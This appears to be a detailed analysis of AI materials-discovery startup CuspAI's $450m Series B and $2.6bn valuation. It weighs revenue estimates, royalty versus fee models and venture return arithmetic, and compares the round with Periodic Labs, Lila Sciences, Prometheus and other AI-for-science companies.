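CuspAI's accounts so far do little to explain the valuation. According to Companies House's *Company Overview for CUSP AI LIMITED (15549537)*, the company was incorporated on 9 March 2024 and its first accounts run to 31 March 2025, more than five months before it announced the Series A. British law also lets small companies file accounts without a profit and loss account. If CuspAI has kept the same financial year, its next accounts are due by the end of December 2026 and will cover the Series A but not the Series B.

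New Market Pitch found two outside estimates of CuspAI's annual revenue, $7.5m from the website Growjo and $3.8m from CompWorth. The valuation is 347 times the first estimate and 684 times the second. Sites like these usually estimate a private company's sales from its headcount and industry, so their figures could easily be several times too high or too low. Even if CuspAI had revenue of $26m a year, the valuation would be 100 times that.

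Public companies sell for much less relative to their revenue. New Market Pitch puts Schrödinger, which sells software for designing molecules, at about four times its revenue, and the AI drug company Recursion at about 25 times. Investors often value fast-growing private companies at higher multiples of the revenue they expect next year. At 30 times, CuspAI would need $87m of revenue to justify its valuation, and at ten times it would need $260m.

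CuspAI has given one figure for its commercial progress. In its review of 2025, the company said that its staff and the value of its contracts had both grown twentyfold in 21 months. New Market Pitch treats this as a sign of real demand but points out that the starting value is missing. Twenty-one months before December 2025 was March 2024, when the founders registered the company. Twentyfold growth from two founders would make 40 people, which fits the 30 or so employees that Kahn reported in September 2025. A company in its first weeks has few contracts or none, so twentyfold growth from there could still leave a small business.

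The best evidence of demand is still the contracts worth tens of millions of dollars that Sun's source described. That total may cover several years of revenue. If CuspAI had signed $30m of three-year contracts, it would earn $10m a year from them, and the valuation would be 260 times that. The contracts may also pay out only if the work reaches certain goals. Their length and conditions are not public.

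### How does CuspAI charge?

According to Sacra, customers pay CuspAI both for access to its software and for a custom search for a particular material. CuspAI's scientists help set the targets for the search and turn the best candidates into a plan for the customer's laboratory.

The company also has projects of its own, but Edwards told Kahn that it had concentrated on partners at first because they brought "clear problems and a clear route to market". Sacra expects CuspAI to eventually seek a share of what its materials earn, through royalties, licences or payments when a project reaches a milestone. This is consistent with Welling's stated plan to keep part of the rights.

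The difference between fees and royalties matters greatly for the valuation. If each project needs several scientists, CuspAI has to hire more of them to earn more fees, as a consultancy does. Sacra warns that CuspAI could remain a "high-touch discovery shop", with lower profit margins than a software company. Royalties depend on how much of the material the partner sells, so they can keep growing for years after the scientists have finished.

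But royalties are usually a small percentage. At an illustrative rate of 3%, partners would have to sell $2.9bn of CuspAI's materials a year for it to earn the $87m calculated above. A partner that has paid for the search, the laboratory tests and the factory will also want to keep most of the rights. CuspAI could keep all the rights in its own projects, but it would then have to pay for the testing or find someone else who would.

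Fees alone are unlikely to justify the valuation. New Market Pitch cites a forecast that the whole market for materials informatics (software and data services for materials research) will reach about $390m a year by 2030, less than a sixth of CuspAI's valuation. Such forecasts depend heavily on what they include, and a broader one for AI in materials discovery reaches $2.8bn. Even on that forecast, CuspAI would need a large part of the market, or a share of the money made from the materials themselves, to justify its valuation.

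### The case for the price

The most persuasive argument for the valuation starts with how much companies already spend on finding materials. Tretikov, Chopin and Schoen (2025) say in *From Algorithms to Atoms*, NEA's explanation of its first investment in CuspAI, that bringing a new material to market often takes a decade or more and costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. A company facing a $100m bill could reasonably pay $5m for a better list of candidates, even if the list was likely to fail. CuspAI can use the same software to look for a battery material or a water filter, so it can try many markets and needs only a few successes.

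CuspAI's investors also think competitors will struggle to copy it. Edwards told UKTN that the company combines its AI with "exclusive data access and close customer partnerships". A competitor could hire equally good researchers and still have less data to train on. But outsiders don't know how long CuspAI's rights to the two crystal databases last, so they can't say how much of the $2.6bn those rights might be worth.

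NEA's 2025 statement reports that 49% of the structures from MOFGEN, CuspAI's generator of metal-organic frameworks, were valid, unique and novel, meaning that they made chemical sense, did not repeat one another and were not already known. Microsoft's model scored 10% and Meta's 16%. This is a large lead, but the models may not have been doing the same task, because the statement contrasts MOFGEN with "simpler inorganic generators". A structure that passes all three tests can still be useless or impossible to make. NEA is also hardly an independent source, because Tretikov, who led its investment, was due to join CuspAI's board after the Series A, according to Quested.

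Coyne of Kleiner Perkins writes that the team "is why it works". Welling's reputation helps to attract researchers, and Edwards has sold unfinished technology to large companies before. At Cambridge Quantum, according to GBx, Edwards won Airbus, BMW, Honeywell and Roche as early customers. CuspAI also has to persuade manufacturers to pay before it has a finished product. But its researchers can leave for better-known AI companies that can offer them more money, so CuspAI will probably spend part of the $450m on keeping them.

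John Doerr, who invested in the Series B, bases his case for the company on its customers. He told Tech.eu that a single platform was "already solving hard problems across industries", from removing PFAS to designing chip materials. The range of partners is impressive for a company founded in 2024. But "solving" is too strong without published laboratory results for either application.

### The case against it

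No CuspAI-designed material is known to be on sale. eWeek points out that even the Kemira project, its most detailed public result, does not show how long the materials would last, what they would cost to make or whether regulators would accept them. If Coyne is right that CuspAI designs materials manufacturers can build, more of its candidates should survive the later stages. But investors agreed to the $2.6bn valuation before CuspAI had published results that would let outsiders check this.

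Adoption may also be slow. Sacra notes that a customer still has to test a new material, qualify it for use, increase production and arrange to buy it, which can take years however quickly CuspAI found it. Royalties on a candidate from 2026 might not start until the 2030s. Sacra also thinks one setback could noticeably reduce the income of a young company with a few long projects.

Tretikov and colleagues at NEA partly address the wait for royalties with the "capex-light" argument that a company using other organisations' laboratories can wait longer. This makes the company less likely to run out of money, but it doesn't bring the royalties forward, and a royalty due in ten years is worth much less to an investor today than one due next year.

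Investors find competition the hardest objection to answer in public. Microsoft and Google DeepMind have published capable models for designing materials, and Sacra asks why a customer would pay a specialist if its cloud provider included similar tools. Older companies such as Citrine Informatics also compete. Citrine already stores research data for large manufacturers, which may prefer to buy new tools from a supplier they know. General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can already propose new materials and simulate them, although the recipes they write are poor.

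CuspAI's defenders can argue that none of these competitors has the same combination of licensed data, laboratory results and access to customers' problems. That argument holds only if CuspAI can apply what it learns from one partner's experiments to its work for another. If each partner insists on keeping its results private, the company will have many separate projects and a much smaller advantage over anyone with a good model.

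New Market Pitch concludes that the valuation is "aggressive but plausible, not fully justified", which seems about right on the public evidence. For the price to look normal today, CuspAI's revenue would have to be many times the outside estimates. Kleiner Perkins and NEA will have seen the real figure, but if it were that high, the company would have had good reason to mention it when it announced the round.

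### Why would an investor accept a high chance of failure?

A venture investor can expect CuspAI to fail and still want its shares, because the investor can lose only the money it puts in but could gain many times that amount.

Suppose a fund pays $26m for 1% of CuspAI at a post-money valuation of $2.6bn. Later rounds reduce its share to 0.7%, and it sells after eight years. The chances and values here are invented:

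| Outcome | Chance | Value of the fund's shares | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuspAI fails | 60% | $0 | $0 |
| CuspAI is worth $4bn | 25% | $28m | $7m |
| CuspAI is worth $50bn | 15% | $350m | $52.5m |

The expected value is the sum of the last column, $59.5m, or 2.3 times what the fund paid. That is a return of about 11% a year, although the fund will most likely lose its whole investment. It can accept that risk because it holds shares in many companies. If it made 20 such investments and their results were independent, it would expect three huge successes, with only a 4% chance of none. In practice the results are not independent, since a general fall in enthusiasm for AI would hurt most of the companies at once.

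Nearly all the expected value comes from the least likely outcome. If the company has a 5% chance of becoming worth $50bn and a 70% chance of failing, the expected value falls to $24.5m, less than the fund paid. Nobody can measure these chances well, so two careful investors could disagree about whether $2.6bn is cheap or expensive.

To be worth $50bn at ten times revenue, CuspAI would need $5bn in annual revenue. If all of that came from 3% royalties, its partners would have to sell about $167bn of CuspAI's materials every year.

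But investors may not have to wait for such sales, because they can sometimes sell their shares to later investors at a higher price. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company, which develops AI for robots, was discussing raising at least $1bn at a valuation of about $20bn. If investors remain this enthusiastic, some of CuspAI's shareholders could make a large profit before it has a material on the market. If they don't, CuspAI may have to sell new shares for less than Kleiner Perkins and NEA paid.

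## How does the round compare with other AI-for-science raises?

CuspAI's $450m round is large for a company that uses AI to design materials, but not the largest. Periodic Labs, an American competitor, appears to have raised $750m in June 2026 at nearly three times CuspAI's valuation. In the same month Prometheus, an engineering company that Jeff Bezos helps run, announced a $12bn round.

### The main rounds since 2025

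The percentages in the table are the amount raised divided by the valuation. If the valuation is post-money, the percentage is the share of the company that the new investors bought. A dash means accounts of the round give no figure or result.

| Company | Field | Date | Stage | Amount | Valuation | Amount ÷ valuation | Most advanced public result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuspAI | Materials | July 2026 | Series B | $450m | $2.6bn | 17% | About 20 candidates for Kemira; carbon capture materials made and tested, according to CuspAI |
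| Periodic Labs | Materials | September 2025 | Seed | $300m | $1.3bn | 23% | — |
| Periodic Labs | Materials | June 2026 | Series A (in filings, not announced) | $750m | $7.5bn | 10% | Neon, a model that interprets X-ray patterns |
| Lila Sciences | Biology, chemistry, materials | March 2025 | Seed | $200m | — | — | — |
| Lila Sciences | Biology, chemistry, materials | October 2025 | Series A | $350m | Over $1.3bn | Under 27% | — |
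| Radical AI | Materials | July 2025 | Seed | $55m | — | — | Robotic laboratories; US Air Force research contract |
| Orbital Industries | Materials | May 2026 | Series B | $50m | — | — | Two products for data centres |
| Discovered Materials | Chip materials | August 2026 | Seed | $9m | — | — | One material with a plausible recipe |
| Isomorphic Labs | Drug design | March 2025 | First outside round | $600m | — | — | AlphaFold 3, with Google DeepMind |
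| Prometheus | Engineering | November 2025 | Series A | $6.2bn | — | — | — |
| Prometheus | Engineering | June 2026 | Series B | $12bn | $41bn | 29% | Trials on two Blue Origin projects |

Periodic does not seem to have announced its Series A. *Periodic Labs* (Maini, 2026), a profile for the research firm Contrary, says that the company was reportedly in talks in March 2026 to raise $500m at a $7bn valuation, and that nobody had confirmed by mid-June that the deal had closed. But *Periodic Labs IPO*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists a $750m round dated 3 June at a post-money valuation of $7.5bn. Forge bases its valuations on certificates of incorporation, in which American companies register new classes of shares. A company normally files the certificate just before issuing the shares, so the round very probably closed.

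Forge also lists two smaller batches of Periodic shares from the same day, $41m at 10% below the main price and $17m at about a third of the main price. Such discounts usually go to investors who put in money earlier and agreed to let the next round set their price. The $41m may be part of the seed money, since it nearly matches the gap between the $300m seed round Periodic announced and the $260m Forge lists.

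### Comparing the valuations

Reports of the same round can give different valuations. In September 2025 Fortune wrote that Periodic had raised $200m at a $1bn valuation, while Maini gives $300m at $1.3bn. SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025) explains most of the difference. The $1bn was a pre-money figure, and adding the $300m gives $1.3bn. The amount raised also grew between the first reports and the announcement, as CuspAI's did, so CuspAI's extra $50m was not unusual.

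The comparison also depends on the date of each round. In September 2025 CuspAI was valued at $520m, 40% of Periodic's valuation. By the summer of 2026 both valuations had risen about fivefold or more, and CuspAI's was 35% of Periodic's. Periodic's share price also rose 4.7-fold in eight months, from $8.78 to $41.61, while CuspAI's probably rose a little under fourfold in ten months.

This may help explain why CuspAI's price rose so quickly in the months before the Series B, although it had published little new work. Investors were also paying far more for its closest competitor, Periodic, so part of the increase probably came from enthusiasm for the whole field. But two companies are a small sample, and Periodic had its own reasons to be worth more, since by March it reportedly had customers in the semiconductor industry and some revenue.

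Neither price is good evidence of technical merit. Maini attributes the rise in Periodic's reported valuation to "early commercial traction rather than a demonstrated scientific breakthrough". Investors also put $300m into Periodic when it was a few months old, mainly because of its founders. Liam Fedus helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk led the GNoME project at Google DeepMind.

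The share of the company sold is a better guide to bargaining power, and Periodic apparently had more than CuspAI. Its new investors got only about 10% of the company for their $750m, while CuspAI's got about 17% for $450m. The stage of the rounds doesn't explain the difference, because companies often sell a smaller share in later rounds, and Periodic's was a Series A while CuspAI's was a Series B.

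Deal terms can also differ. Forge lists Periodic's new shares as preferred, and CuspAI's may be too, but nobody can say which price is more generous without knowing the terms of both deals.

According to Maini, Recursion and Schrödinger had a combined market value of $2.8bn in June 2026, only slightly more than CuspAI's $2.6bn, even though the two companies together had about $320m in annual revenue.

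### The other materials companies

CuspAI's $30m seed round in June 2024 was the largest for a materials AI company at the time, Edwards told Fortune. Lila's seed round nine months later was almost seven times as large, and Periodic's was ten times. Fortune suggested that competition from these companies might have prompted CuspAI to raise its Series A.

Flagship Pioneering, an American firm that founds biotechnology companies, started Lila in 2023. Lila wants to build what it calls "scientific superintelligence", using automated laboratories for biology and chemistry as well as materials. By Maini's count it has raised $551m, almost exactly what CuspAI raised in its Series A and Series B together. Lila's $1.3bn valuation is half of CuspAI's, but it was set nine months earlier, so the difference doesn't show that investors in July 2026 would have preferred CuspAI.

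Radical AI is closer to Periodic in method, but its first market is defence. RTX Ventures, the investment arm of an American aerospace and defence company, led its seed round. A month later the US Air Force gave Radical a contract to look for alloys that could survive hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound).

Orbital Industries, formerly Orbital Materials, is the nearest British comparison. It raised $50m, a ninth of CuspAI's round (Kahn, *Orbital Industries, startup using AI to discover exotic new materials*, 2026). The venture firm Plural led the round (Tech Times, *Orbital Industries Raises $50M to Use AI for Discovering Exotic New Materials*, 2026). Orbital is developing its own products, and Kahn says the first two are for data centres. If they sell, Orbital will have shown that its AI research can lead to products people buy, which CuspAI has not shown, and will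 have done so with much less money. CuspAI's simulation program, kUPS, can run Orbital's model, Orb.

Discovered Materials, whose benchmark found that general AI models write poor recipes for new materials, raised only $9m. Lightspeed India Partners led the round, according to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August*. The gap between $9m and $750m shows that investors are not giving large sums to every company in the field.

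Several investors have backed more than one competitor. Nvidia has invested in Periodic, Lila and Radical AI as well as CuspAI. Bezos personally joined Periodic's seed round ten months before his family office's investment in CuspAI became official. These investors seem to want a stake in whichever company succeeds, so their investments are better evidence that they believe in the field than that they prefer CuspAI.

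### Own laboratories or partners' laboratories?

Periodic, Lila and Radical AI have built their own automated laboratories, while CuspAI sends its candidates to other organisations through the Foundry. This is the main difference in approach among the materials companies, and it affects what data they get, how quickly they learn and how much they spend.

In Periodic's system, a language model reads published research and runs simulations to narrow down the candidates. Robots then mix powders of existing materials in the chosen proportions and heat them until they react. Instruments measure the product, and the result goes back to the model. Çubuk compares the skill the robots need to that of the coffee-making robots in some airports.

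The results also serve as a reward for training. ChatGPT learned partly from people who compared two answers and picked the better one. Periodic wants its model to learn similarly from experiments, with a proposal earning a high score if the material turns out as predicted. Because the score comes from a measurement, the model can't improve it by sounding convincing.

Fedus makes the case for this in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), the Chinese technology site 机器之心's account of a podcast interview. The site contrasts materials science with mathematics, where AI has advanced quickly partly because a computer can check a proof. OpenAI had just published 722 mathematical manuscripts, some with proofs that software could verify. But no program can settle whether a new alloy will crack when it gets hot, so someone has to test it by heating it.

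Fedus considers published experiments a poor substitute. Two groups can run the same experiment and reach different conclusions, papers leave out important details, and failures are rarely published. Maini gives the example of formation enthalpy, the energy needed to assemble atoms into a particular structure. Published values vary so much that a model trained on them can't reliably choose the next compound to make.

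This argument has some force against CuspAI, which trains on published crystal structures and articles. CuspAI also plans to learn from its partners' failures, but it would need 15 laboratories to record their work in the same way. Periodic found this hard even in one building, because it needs to know the purpose and method of each experiment as well as the result. It first asked the scientists to wear cameras, which they disliked, and now relies on voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

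Measurements from one laboratory are also easier to compare. If its instrument reads 20% too high for every material, the ranking will still be right. But if two materials are measured in different laboratories, and one instrument reads high while the other reads low, the worse material may come out on top.

A company with its own laboratory can also learn faster. Suppose it gets results in three days, while a network of partners takes six weeks. The company can complete about 120 rounds of experiments in a year, and the network only eight or nine. If 15 partners each test a batch in each round, the network will test about 130 batches, slightly more than the single laboratory, but its model can use one round's results to choose the next round's experiments far less often.

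These times are invented, and real ones will depend on the material. Speed has also created a new problem for Periodic. Soon after the company set up its small laboratory, its scientists said they couldn't make sense of so much data and needed help.

Neon, a language model with about a trillion parameters that Periodic released in September 2026, deals with part of this problem. Periodic trained it on its own laboratory data to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns. A-Lab's trouble with such patterns shows why this task matters. Neon beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test that Periodic designed. This gives Periodic a public result that depends on having its own laboratory, though it doesn't show that the company has found a useful material.

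Working with partners lets CuspAI use equipment that already exists and drop a type of material that doesn't sell. It would otherwise have to build several kinds of laboratory to make everything its customers want. Periodic's first laboratory makes materials from powders, which works for many superconductors and magnets. But chemists usually make metal-organic frameworks, such as those CuspAI designed for Kemira, in a liquid, and chipmakers often need films a few atoms thick.

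It also costs less, as NEA points out, and Maini warns that an automated laboratory is expensive to run. Periodic's main goal is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, which physicists have sought for decades. If the company went several years without an important discovery, each new round would be harder to raise.

CuspAI has to wait its turn in partners' laboratories and agree who owns the data, whereas a company with its own laboratory decides what to test first and keeps every result. But a partner that plans to manufacture a material may learn more by making it with its own equipment than by reading another company's results.

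Periodic has the stronger argument on data quality, but that may not be enough to win customers. Its founders admit they don't know how well a model that learns from superconductors will predict the behaviour of magnets, let alone less similar materials. If the model needs new experiments for each type of material, Periodic will have to build more laboratories or, like CuspAI, find partners. CuspAI may build a laboratory of its own. Its project with Singapore's A*STAR already includes robotic synthesis, and it can now afford a small one.

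### Prometheus

Prometheus has raised far more than CuspAI's $450m. Foresite Labs, a company that develops start-ups, helped to create Prometheus in 2024, and Jeff Bezos was a founding investor. News of its first $6.2bn broke in November 2025. Goldman (2025) wrote in *Jeff Bezos is putting $6.2 billion and himself as co-CEO* that the money would make Prometheus one of the best-funded young companies in the world.

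On 11 June 2026 Prometheus announced a $12bn Series B at a valuation of about $41bn. JPMorgan, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs, DST Global and Arch Venture Partners invested, according to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026). GeekWire (2026) reported that Bezos was the largest backer of the first round and also invested in the second. He runs the company with Vik Bajaj, a former Google executive. It is Bezos' first job as a chief executive since he left that post at Amazon in 2021.

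Prometheus's two rounds add up to $18.2bn, but the company has raised only about $14.5bn. The $12bn second round included some earlier commitments, according to *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”* (宇航猿, 2026), a Chinese report on a talk that Bezos and Bajaj gave in November. If the first $6.2bn is counted in full, the second round brought in about $8.3bn of new money, which would be 20% of the valuation instead of the 29% in the table.

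Much of the money goes on computing. In CNBC's *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026), the transcript of an interview on the day of the announcement, Bezos also says that Prometheus has to create its own training data, which he calls "a very expensive investment". Language models can learn from the internet, but the details of how to make a jet engine aren't there. Prometheus produces some of its training data by simulating heat, forces and electromagnetic fields.

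It aims to build an "artificial general engineer", a set of tools that engineers can use to turn an idea into a design that a factory can make. Bezos told Axios that getting 10% more thrust from an existing jet engine could take ten years, and he wants to make such projects at least ten times faster. In November he said the system could design an analogue chip, a radio or a valve in 12 hours, work that would take 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months.

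The company also described a test in which an engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter asked the system, in a single prompt, to design one. The system compared several layouts and chose two rotors on the same axis, much like NASA's, then calculated details such as blade width. This is impressive, but NASA's design is famous, so the test doesn't show that the system would have found it without having seen it.

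Blue Origin, Bezos's rocket company, is trying Prometheus's tools on two projects, but Prometheus has given no release date. It had about 150 employees in June and 250 by November. One of its early researchers told the press anonymously that there was no such thing as a general engineer, because the branches of engineering differ so much.

CuspAI works at a much smaller physical scale than Prometheus. If a chemical plant needs a valve that resists acid, Prometheus might design the valve's shape and work out how to manufacture it, while CuspAI might look for a better metal or coating. The two companies could complement each other well. Bezos names ASML as a company that could use Prometheus's tools, and ASML is already one of CuspAI's customers.

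They could also compete. Prometheus has hired chemists and materials specialists, and in the CNBC interview the presenter David Faber included chips and batteries among its targets. The Next Web's *Bezos’s Prometheus raises $12 billion at $41 billion valuation* (2026) adds drug discovery. When Prometheus's existence first became public, SiliconANGLE (2025) found it unclear whether the company would look for new materials as Periodic does. Since then, Prometheus has publicly described its work mainly as designing and making objects.

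Both companies hope to earn more than software fees. CuspAI wants royalties on materials, while Prometheus plans to invest in some of the manufacturers that use its tools. Earlier reports said Bezos wanted to raise as much as $100bn for a related fund to buy industrial companies. He told CNBC in June that Prometheus might buy "parts of companies", but that it was too early to say much.

The documented link between CuspAI and Prometheus is Bezos, who is co-chief executive of Prometheus and whose family office owns shares in CuspAI. Neither company seems to have announced a joint project, a supply agreement or an exchange of data. Prometheus says it has no corporate ties even to Amazon or Blue Origin, so the Bezos connection is not a good reason to assume that CuspAI will do its materials research.

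### Drug design

Isomorphic Labs raised $600m in March 2025, its first funding from outside its parent company, Alphabet. The American investment firm Thrive Capital led the round. Isomorphic helped Google DeepMind develop AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together.

Xaira Therapeutics started with even more money, over $1bn, but announced it in April 2024, before the period the table covers. Arch and Foresite Labs backed Xaira from the start and have also been involved in Prometheus. A small group of American investors has therefore helped to set the scale of several of these companies.

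Drug and materials companies both use AI to choose molecules, but their finances differ. Drug developers pay for clinical trials, which most drugs fail, but a drug can sell for thousands of dollars a gram and its patent can keep competitors out for years. A filter material may have to sell by the tonne at a price close to activated carbon's. An investor could reasonably pay more for Isomorphic than for CuspAI without thinking Isomorphic's AI was better.

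Isomorphic also has deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis, which agreed in January 2024 to pay it a combined $82.5m upfront, and far more if its drugs succeeded. CuspAI's partners have not disclosed what they pay.

### Britain, Europe and the wider sector

CuspAI's round was large for a British start-up, but the chip designer Fractile raised at least 50% more in November. Fractile is hardly a safer investment than CuspAI, since it had to persuade investors that it could compete with Nvidia. In February, the Dutch company Axelera AI raised about half as much as CuspAI.

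A round of this size was not rare worldwide. AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026) lists rounds ranging from $300m to more than $2.8bn. CuspAI's $450m round was large enough for such a list, as were rounds raised by companies working on fusion, small nuclear reactors and military drones.

Totals for AI for science depend heavily on which companies they include. The rounds of the six materials companies in the table, plus CuspAI's $100m Series A, total about $2.3bn, of which CuspAI raised almost a quarter. Prometheus alone raised more than six times as much as all six, so a total that counts engineering as science would be far larger and consist mostly of Prometheus's funding. Even the $2.3bn includes funding for Lila's work in biology, and it covers only the companies listed here.

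By Maini's figures, companies worldwide spend nearly $1.3tn a year on research and development, so $2.3bn over two years is a small amount to invest in changing how they do it. Andreessen Horowitz, which led Periodic's seed round, described the possible market as industries worth about $15tn a year. But the $15tn covers everything those industries make and sell. CuspAI and Periodic will earn only what customers will pay for a better material, and neither has yet shown how much that is.
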